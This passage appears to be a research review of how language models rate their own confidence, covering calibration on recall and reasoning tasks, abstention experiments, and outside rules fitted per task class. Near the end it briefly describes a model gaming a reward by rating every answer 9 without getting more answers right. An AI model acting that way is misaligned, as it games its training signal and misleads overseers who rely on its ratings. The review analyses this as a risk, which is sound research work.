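GPT-5.4 and Claude were both better calibrated on trivia. But GPT-5.4's self-ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination) better on mathematics and logic, and Claude's did so on mathematics when it gave them after seeing its answer. A model's self-ratings can therefore have worse calibration but better discrimination on reasoning tasks.

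The study's limit of 450 tokens per reply may have raised the AUROC on mathematics and logic, because a solution that stops halfway is easy to recognise as a failure and a model might be able to predict which problems need a long solution. Marking may also have lowered the AUROC on trivia, if the matching procedure rejected some correct answers. The results are evidence against a general rule that reasoning failures are harder to predict, but given these possible effects, they don't show that such failures are generally easier to predict.

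Calibration also doesn't depend simply on whether a task requires recall or reasoning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to be overconfident both on logical reasoning and on detecting hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a model.

### When a memory is old or incomplete

A model asked to recall a fact may have a complete and current memory of it, a partial or outdated one, or none. It may also read the answer in a document supplied with the question. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares models' confidence when their competence comes from different sources. It covers smaller models, models with partly degraded memory, models whose reasoning is cut short, models whose weights are stored less precisely, and models that answer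 from supplied evidence.

Models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration. Models were much more overconfident when they relied on partial or stale memory than when they knew nothing or reasoned from supplied evidence. In some narrow ranges of degradation, models lost much of their ability but stayed highly confident.

For example, suppose a model learned the names of the leaders of 100 companies, 40 of whom have since been replaced. The model recalls all 100 names with equal ease and gives each answer a confidence of 90%. Only 60 are still right, so it is overconfident by 30 points, and because its ratings are all the same, they can't identify the outdated names. Asked about 100 companies it has never encountered, it might give a confidence of 10% and get two right. It would be far less accurate on this second set but much better calibrated, with a gap of only 8 points.

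This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that trained forecasts followed how concentrated a model's answer probabilities were more closely than they followed its accuracy, since a stale memory can concentrate probability on the wrong answer. But the overconfidence result concerns calibration and does not by itself show how well ratings tell correct answers from incorrect ones within each kind of memory.

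The same problem may affect Kale's results in Marathi, an Indian language. Translating the trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi changed the models' calibration error by at most about 0.05. But GPT-5.4's calibration error after answering rose from 0.194 on English trivia to 0.287 on 201 new questions about local events, taken from Marathi news reports, and its AUROC fell from 0.606 to 0.579. Claude's calibration error rose from 0.077 to 0.255, and its AUROC fell from 0.703 to 0.616. Patchy knowledge of local events could explain this, though Kale warns that the local questions also differed from the translated ones in other ways.

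Two annotators also sorted 200 of the models' wrong answers by cause. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, at 84% before answering and 76% after, and failures of reasoning had the lowest. The first result is partly built into the categories, because the annotators counted facts as invented only if the model stated them confidently, and counted open hedging as a gap in knowledge. The low confidence in failed reasoning is more informative, because it suggests that the models' confidence gave some signal of those failures.

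Memorisation can also lead a model to overrate its reasoning. *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale) links inflated self-assessments in science and mathematics to memorised solutions. A model that has memorised some solutions may assume that it can solve other problems of similar complexity.

### Why did the Delegate Game find no difference?

Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions in how well models decided what to delegate. The main studies measured different things:

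| Study | Signal | Models | Reasoning questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Probe trained on trivia, before the answer | Six open-weight models, 2024 to early 2025 | School word problems | Better on most recall |
| Ackerman | Decision to answer or delegate | 17 models, 2024 to August 2025 | Science questions, with and without options | No significant difference |
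| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Best of seven ratings, after the answer | 12 models, including GPT-5.2 mini | Many kinds, often with options | Better on recall |
| Kale | Stated confidence, before and after the answer | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics and logic puzzles | Mostly worse on recall |

The probe result is compatible with Ackerman's, because probes trained on the word problems themselves did reasonably well. A model could therefore have separate signals for the two kinds of task and use both equally well in the Delegate Game.

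"Reasoning" also means different things in these studies. Outside thinking mode, the models in the Delegate Game mostly chose without working through the science question in writing. Their success depended on what they could compute during a short reply, with no long solution where a later step could go wrong. In that respect, the science questions were closer to recall than a mathematics problem that takes thousands of tokens to solve.

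Question format explains part of the early disagreement within Ackerman's project. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, several models that had seemed unable to judge factual questions succeeded when those questions came with answer options. Models did substantially worse on the reasoning questions when the options were removed. If the experiment had used only the original versions, much of this effect would have looked like a difference between factual and reasoning questions.

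Another possible explanation is that failures of recall are easier for anyone to foresee. Ackerman controlled for several visible signs of difficulty, while the regression on task classes controlled only for average accuracy on each task. If obscure facts are easy to recognise as obscure, controlling for those signs would weaken the signal more for recall than for other tasks and close the gap.

Moran and Whiting provide some support for this. They found that the correlation between the models' shared confidence and their shared success was 0.59 for factual questions, 0.43 for olympiad mathematics, 0.28 for scientific code and 0.21 for competition mathematics. Their method's assumptions fail on the mathematics and code questions, so they treat those results as exploratory. Shared difficulty is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ashuach and colleagues found a small model-specific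 signal for facts but none for mathematics.

A result of P = 0.32 doesn't show that the two kinds of question are equal. The correlations in the Delegate Game were all weak, so random variation could have hidden a modest difference.

### Early cues and later mistakes

If the gap is real, the most natural explanation is timing. A model usually has a fact or lacks it from the start, but as Park and colleagues argue, whether it can solve a problem may become clear only during the attempt. Kumaran and colleagues studied factual questions to isolate uncertainty about recall. They leave open whether confidence guides behaviour in the same way when uncertainty is spread over long reasoning.

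Suppose every problem in a set takes ten steps and the model has a 95% chance of getting each step right. It will solve about 60% of the problems. If the mistakes are random, the best possible forecast before an attempt is 60% for every problem, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the model then detects half of its failed solutions after answering, and gives those low confidence and all the others the same high confidence, its ratings will have an AUROC of 0.75.

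On this account, seeing the answer should improve ratings more for reasoning than for recall. Kale's results partly test this and are inconsistent. On trivia, AUROC rose by about 0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Claude. On mathematics, it rose by 0.03 for GPT-5.4 and 0.29 for Claude. On logic, it barely changed for GPT-5.4 and fell by 0.07 for Claude, which also became more overconfident. Kale suggests that writing out a long argument can produce false certainty. If so, a model's written reasoning may contain evidence of a mistake and still make the model more confident in its answer.

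Some of that evidence is visible in the text of the model's attempted answer. Moran and Whiting also trained a version of their simple text classifier on this text, using surface features such as length and words like "wait", "stuck" and "guess". The table compares its AUROC with that of the question-only version.

| Questions | Model | Question only | Question and attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific code | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.543 | 0.858 |
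| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.564 | 0.754 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.634 | 0.756 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.662 | 0.766 |
| Facts | GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.579 |
| Facts | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.536 | 0.582 |
| Mixed exam questions | GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.657 |

Including the attempt helped the classifier most on code and mathematics and much less on factual questions, as the explanation predicts. A reader can inspect an attempted proof or program, but a wrong name looks much like a right one. The comparison is rough because it mostly uses a different model for each set of questions, and because a longer attempt gives the classifier more words to count.

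Different kinds of reasoning may also share a signal. *Confidence is Not Competence* (Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear probe could read a model's "solvability belief", its internal assessment of whether it can solve a problem, across mathematics, code, planning and logic. But the model's patterns of activity during this assessment differed from those while it solved the problem. A model may therefore assess many reasoning problems in a similar way beforehand, even if that assessment has little to do with how the solution goes.

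Training could contribute too. Developers often train models on mathematics and code with rewards for correct final answers. Moran and Whiting point out that this encourages overconfidence, because admitting doubt gets no reward and a confident mistake gets no extra penalty. They did not test this by training models with different rewards. This kind of training would also explain high confidence on reasoning tasks better than it would explain a failure to rank right answers above wrong ones.

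To separate these explanations, researchers could write questions that take one, two, four or eight steps from facts the model reliably recalls, all with the same answer format. The model would rate its chance of success before, during and after each attempt. If mistakes made during the attempt are the cause, forecasts made beforehand should become less accurate as the number of steps grows, and ratings should improve as the model works. If the ratings stay inaccurate after a mistake appears in the text, the model is failing to recognise it.

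## When can a self-rating be used to decide whether to answer?

A self-rating is most useful for deciding whether a model should answer when the decision follows a separate rule fitted to graded answers to similar questions. Models that decide for themselves often give informative ratings but answer even when those ratings are low, or decline many questions from one test without picking out the ones they would get wrong.

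### Asking for a rating before the choice

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave six of their models the hard questions under six conditions. In one, the model had to answer every question. In another, it could reply "ABSTAIN" instead. In three others, it could also abstain, but first had to give one rating, of its confidence, its ability or the effort it would need. In the last, it gave all three ratings before choosing whether to answer.

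The researchers treated each refusal as a prediction of failure and checked it against the model's answer in the forced condition. Precision is the share of declined questions that the model got wrong when forced to answer. Recall is the share of all the questions it got wrong when forced to answer that it declined when given the choice. The abstention score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

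| Model | Accuracy when forced | F1, no rating | F1, confidence | F1, effort | F1, ability | F1, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 0.387 | 0.419 | 0.425 | 0.416 | 0.426 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 0.323 | 0.487 | 0.594 | 0.560 | 0.579 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 0.424 | 0.468 | 0.546 | 0.482 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 0.037 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
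| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 27.7% | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.186 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 0.126 | 0.176 | 0.060 | 0.154 | 0.184 |

Rating effort before deciding whether to answer helped Claude and DeepSeek most. Claude's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 32.2% with no rating, 35.2% after a confidence rating and 39.4% after an effort rating. GPT and Qwen did almost equally well with either rating. Gemini declined only about 2% of the questions under any condition, although it got nearly half of all the questions wrong. Llama's score fell by half when it rated its effort.

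F1 is a flawed measure here because a model that gets most answers wrong can score well by refusing often. Claude got 72% of the questions wrong when forced to answer, so declining every question would have given it an F1 of 0.84. The published figures imply that it declined about 15% of questions with no rating, 26% after rating confidence and 33% after rating effort. In each case, it had got between 92% and 95% of the declined questions wrong when forced to answer, so its refusals were much better than random. The effort rating mainly made them more frequent.

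Most of the additional refusals came from one test. The table shows Claude's results on four of the nine question sets, including MMLU-Pro (general exam questions) and the mathematics and science parts of Humanity's Last Exam.

| Questions | Right when forced | Declined, confidence | Declined, effort | Right among answered, confidence | Right among answered, effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (AA-Omniscience) | 21.7% | 57.7% | 60.9% | 44.0% | 50.3% |
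| Expert mathematics | 4.1% | 36.1% | 67.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Expert science | 7.8% | 25.5% | 32.9% | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| General exam questions | 61.6% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 63.4% | 64.9% |

After rating its effort, Claude declined two-thirds of the expert mathematics questions, but it did no better on the remaining third than it had on the whole set. Its overall accuracy improved because it answered fewer questions from a test it nearly always fails. A developer who knew that could have blocked the whole test without asking for ratings. On obscure facts, Claude picked out many of the questions it would get wrong. But it did most of this even without a rating, declining 55% of the questions and getting 43.8% of the rest right. That test's prompt already encourages admitting ignorance.

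Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested how well the ratings ordered the questions, regardless of what the model then chose to do. They kept the questions with the most optimistic ratings, computed the model's accuracy on them, and averaged the result over every possible share of questions kept. Effort ratings gave a higher average than confidence ratings only for Gemini (0.719 against 0.663) and Llama (0.436 against 0.385). Confidence did better for the other four models, though only slightly for DeepSeek.

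These results don't match the abstention scores. Claude's choices about whether to answer improved most after it rated its effort, yet its effort ratings ordered the questions less well than its confidence ratings did (0.490 against 0.517). Asking about effort seems to have made Claude more willing to decline questions, but no better at telling which ones to decline. Gemini's effort ratings were quite informative, since a random order would have scored about 0.52, but it hardly acted on them. This pattern, monitoring without control, suggests that someone else could use Gemini's ratings better than Gemini does.

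### Telling the model what a mistake costs

The instructions about abstaining didn't specify how bad a wrong answer would be, so the models may have had no reason to be careful. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested prompts that included a scoring rule. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and abstaining earned *t* points. To get the highest expected score, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, so raising *t* should make it abstain more often. Moon tested this on short factual questions with 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters).

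The size of the threshold *t* made almost no difference to how often models abstained. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Models also answered some questions at a high threshold after declining them at a lower one, which is inconsistent unless their estimate of their chances changed. Without the added line, this happened on up to 40% of a model's questions.

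A lack of self-knowledge can't fully explain these results. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was right and asked whether they would give it. Their response to the threshold was only 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, though, they would have scored higher by declining every question.

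Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to make the right decision at two thresholds. The model didn't follow other thresholds consistently, and it stopped abstaining when the prompt contained one extra line. A version trained at four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but its decisions still broke the rule too often.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) also found a gap between what models report and what they do. Models placed bets that were inconsistent with their stated beliefs, changed some answers they were confident in, and kept others they doubted. Better-calibrated models were sometimes less consistent than weaker ones. The ratings still have some connection with behaviour. In the abstention experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, stated confidence and the model's answer probabilities each helped predict refusals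 in all four models, even when the analysis included the other. The two signals had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, so a rule that uses both may do better than one that uses either alone.

### Letting an outside procedure use the ratings

Moon also used an outside rule, instead of the model, to decide whether to answer. The rule converted each model's P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being correct, into a success rate using marked answers, and accepted the answer only if that rate was above the threshold. By design, raising the threshold never increases the number of questions answered. With marked answers from the same set of questions, the rule clearly beat the prompt with the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75.

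*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* uses ratings to decide when a model should try again. Since low confidence didn't reliably make the models in that study reason for longer, the researchers built a procedure around Claude Sonnet 4.6 to act on its ratings:

1. Before working on a problem, the model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly it feels that it knows the answer.
2. It solves the problem, then rates its confidence in the answer and gives a reason.
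3. A small classifier reads the two ratings and decides whether to accept the answer or ask for another attempt. The researchers fitted it beforehand to 100 marked problems that did not appear in the tests.
4. Each new attempt shows the model its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier working, so that it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate run of the model compares them and picks one. It doesn't see the ratings.

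The procedure raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 problems in science, programming and reasoning about images. It made 2.4 attempts per problem on average and raised the cost from $0.29 to $0.78. Always making four attempts and then picking one was less accurate, at 53.7%, and cost $1.42.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the ratings. In a smaller test on 100 problems, a single attempt got 44.0% right, the full procedure got 47.0%, and retrying at random with the same average number of attempts got 45.7%. With so few problems, the 1.3-point difference between the last two could easily be chance, so much of the benefit may come from having more attempts. A simpler rule that multiplied the two ratings using a fixed formula got 42.0%, which suggests that fitting the rule to outcomes matters, although that difference is also uncertain.

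The ratings distinguished between problems much better than between attempts at the same problem. Their standard deviation was 0.270 across problems, but the median standard deviation within a problem was 0.048. Always making four attempts and picking the highest-rated one gave 44.0% accuracy, the same as making a single attempt. The procedure therefore uses ratings to decide whether to continue but hides them when it chooses an answer.

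The same kind of rule could decline a problem or pass it to a person instead of retrying. The researchers did not test this, and they ran the full procedure only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also checked the ratings of eight other models on the 100 marked problems. Most models' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but were far from the models' actual accuracy. GPT-OSS's ratings after answering had an AUROC of 0.87 and a calibration error of 0.41. Fitting a classifier to its two ratings reduced the calibration error to 0.06. That figure is probably too low, because the researchers compared 134 versions of the classifier on the same 100 problems and kept the best.

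### Fitting the rule to the class of task

An outside rule needs to know what a rating means, and this can differ from one kind of task to another. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a score that is too high for academic citations and too low for state capitals. The errors cancel, so the score can be perfectly calibrated on average and wrong for both. A service that handles both should therefore fit its rule separately to each class of task, in the following steps:

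1. Identify the class of the request, such as recalling a fact or reasoning in several steps.
2. Collect marked answers from that class, along with the model's ratings, and choose the rating that best separates the right answers from the wrong ones.
3. Using other marked answers from the same class, find how often the model is right at each value of that rating.
4. Work out from the cost of a mistake how likely an answer must be to be right, and let through only answers above that threshold.
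5. Repeat the measurements whenever the model, the prompt or the reasoning setting changes.

The findings on task types are only a starting point for the second step. Effort ratings often suited reasoning tasks, and ability or confidence ratings often suited recall tasks, but GPT was an exception and the evidence for recall comes from very few tasks. The wording and timing of the question should also stay the same, since effort ratings given before an answer may work differently from those given after it.

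With enough marked answers, several ratings can be combined. Bhattacharyya and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to all seven of their ratings within each class and tested it on held-out answers. Compared with the best single rating, this raised the AUROC by 5.9 points for mathematical reasoning but only 0.8 points for retrieval.

The third step uses different answers from the second because the rating that performs best on one sample may have done so partly by luck, and its success rates in that sample would then look too good. This step is easier because models use only a few values on a rating scale. There may be only four or five success rates to estimate for each class, and values with few answers can share an estimate with neighbouring values.

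The last step is necessary because the same number can mean something quite different in another model. On the 100 marked problems in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, the calibration error of ratings given after answering was 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Flash, so a rule fitted to one would work badly with the other. Rechecking is difficult in practice because when a system declines a question, it gets no record of whether its answer would have been right. To keep the success rates up to date, the system needs to have the model answer some of the declined questions anyway and mark the results without showing them to users.

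Even a correctly identified class may be too broad. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) adjusted scores for the answers of a small model, Qwen3-8B, until they were well calibrated within each topic. Among answers about computer security with a score between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But the model was right only 50.0% of the time when it had considered several possible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% of the time when it had not, even though the average score was about 76% in both groups.

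Fedorova and colleagues reduce such errors by treating features of the reasoning as extra groups. Their method finds the group and score where the gap between score and accuracy matters most, changes the score there to the observed accuracy, and repeats until no large gap is left. Using these groups along with topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

### How much does choosing by class gain?

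Across 17 classes of task, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that using the best rating for each class gave an average AUROC of 0.710, which was 4.6 points higher than always using confidence and 2.8 points higher than always using effort. AUROC measures how well the ratings rank answers, so a 4.6-point gain does not mean that the models made 4.6% fewer mistakes or that a system would decline 4.6% more of the wrong answers.

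The gains are also likely to be too high, for the same reason as the study's headline result. The researchers chose the best rating for each class on the same pooled answers used for the comparison, and they describe no separate test set. The 17 classes overlap, so they aren't independent evidence.

The gain over effort comes from only five classes, because effort was already the best rating in the other 12. Two of the five, factual knowledge and tasks that require evaluation, account for nearly three-quarters of the gain. Both include AA-Omniscience, which has an unusual prompt. The gain over confidence is more widespread. It was negligible for GPT but ranged from 1.5 to 10.9 points for Claude, depending on how the researchers sorted the tasks.

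Besides helping to choose the best rating, knowing the class makes it possible to convert ratings into success rates separately for each class. This can improve decisions even if the same rating is best for every class. AUROC computed within a class can't measure that improvement, because it depends only on the order of the answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 2, and declining earns nothing. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from answering is

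$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

This is above zero when $p$ is greater than 2/3. More generally, if a right answer earns $g$ and a wrong one costs $c$, the model should answer when

$$p > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

As Moon notes, C. K. Chow showed in 1970 that a threshold of this kind is the best possible rule. Under the scoring in Moon's prompts, a threshold of $t$ is equivalent to a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so a threshold of 2/3 corresponds to a penalty of 2.

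As a made-up example, suppose a model rates its confidence 8 out of 10 on many questions, half of them recall and half reasoning. When its answers are marked, 85% of the recall answers are correct but only 45% of the reasoning answers are.

| | Right at a rating of 8 | Expected score from answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | +0.55 | Answer |
| Reasoning | 45% | −0.65 | Decline |
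| Both together | 65% | −0.05 | Decline |

Across all the questions together, a rating of 8 corresponds to 65% accuracy, just below the threshold for answering. A single rule fitted to all of them therefore declines every question with that rating and gives up 0.55 points on each recall question. Fitting a separate rule to each class means answering the recall questions and declining the others, which earns an average of 0.275 points per question.

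The pooled rule also depends on the mixture of questions. If 60% were recall questions, a rating of 8 would correspond to 69% accuracy overall, and the rule would answer every question. It would then score only 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.33 for the separate rules, because mistakes on reasoning would cancel most of the gains on recall. With the same model, changing the mixture would make the pooled rule answer reasoning questions it should skip, instead of skipping recall questions it should answer.

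The threshold for answering rises when the model can pass a question to someone else, because declining can then earn points. Suppose a human expert would be right 90% of the time and each question passed on deducts 0.3 points. Passing a question on then earns 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the model should answer only when $3p - 2$ is above 0.4, or $p$ is above 80%. At a rating of 8, it should still answer recall questions itself but pass reasoning questions to the expert.

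The success rates also have to be precise enough to compare with the threshold. If 17 of 20 marked recall answers with a rating of 8 were right, the observed rate would be 85%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 95%, which includes the threshold of 2/3. If 85 of 100 were right, the interval would run from about 77% to 91%, and the decision to answer would be fairly safe. Rates close to the threshold need more marked answers, although a wrong decision there also does less harm.

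### Conditions under which this fails

Real requests don't come with class labels, and many belong to more than one class. For example, a question about treatment may require a model to recall a drug's dose and then reason about a patient's other illnesses. Fedorova and colleagues suggest grouping unlabeled requests by the similarity of their text, but these groups may not reflect the differences that affect whether the model succeeds.

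Some mistakes in sorting questions are tolerable. In the example with equal numbers of recall and reasoning questions, mislabelling 10% of each class would lower the average score from 0.275 to 0.215. Answering only the questions that looked like recall would still score better than declining them all until the error rate reached about 46%. This assumes that mislabelled questions are no harder than others in their class. If the reasoning questions that look like recall are also unusually misleading, the losses would be greater.

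**Without marked answers**, nobody can tell whether a rating of 8 means an 85% or a 45% success rate. Borrowing marked answers from a similar task is risky. When Moon fitted the outside rule to TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than telling the models they could abstain. Both question sets test factual recall, so success rates did not carry over even between tasks of the same class.

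Ratings can still help rank work in this situation. If a reviewer has time to check one answer in ten, checking those with the highest effort ratings may be better than checking at random, but the ranking doesn't show whether the other nine are safe to use. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend effort as the default when the type of task is unknown, though confidence may be the better default for a model like GPT.

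A self-rating is harder to use for open-ended work, because setting a threshold requires a definition of success, and an essay, a piece of advice or a long conversation may not be simply right or wrong. Reviewers could mark each piece as acceptable or not, but a threshold fitted to their marks would predict only whether those reviewers will accept it. A single rating is also a poor guide to a long report in which most statements are right and one is badly wrong.

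Self-ratings can stop being informative when they become a training target. If a developer rewards a model whenever its rating is high enough for its answer to be accepted, the model can earn the reward by rating everything 9, without getting any more answers right. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this by correcting scores after the model has answered and never using them as a reward. Rewarding a model for ratings that match outcomes, by contrast, improved calibration in Hathidara's agent. But this training also changes what each rating means, so success rates measured beforehand no longer apply.
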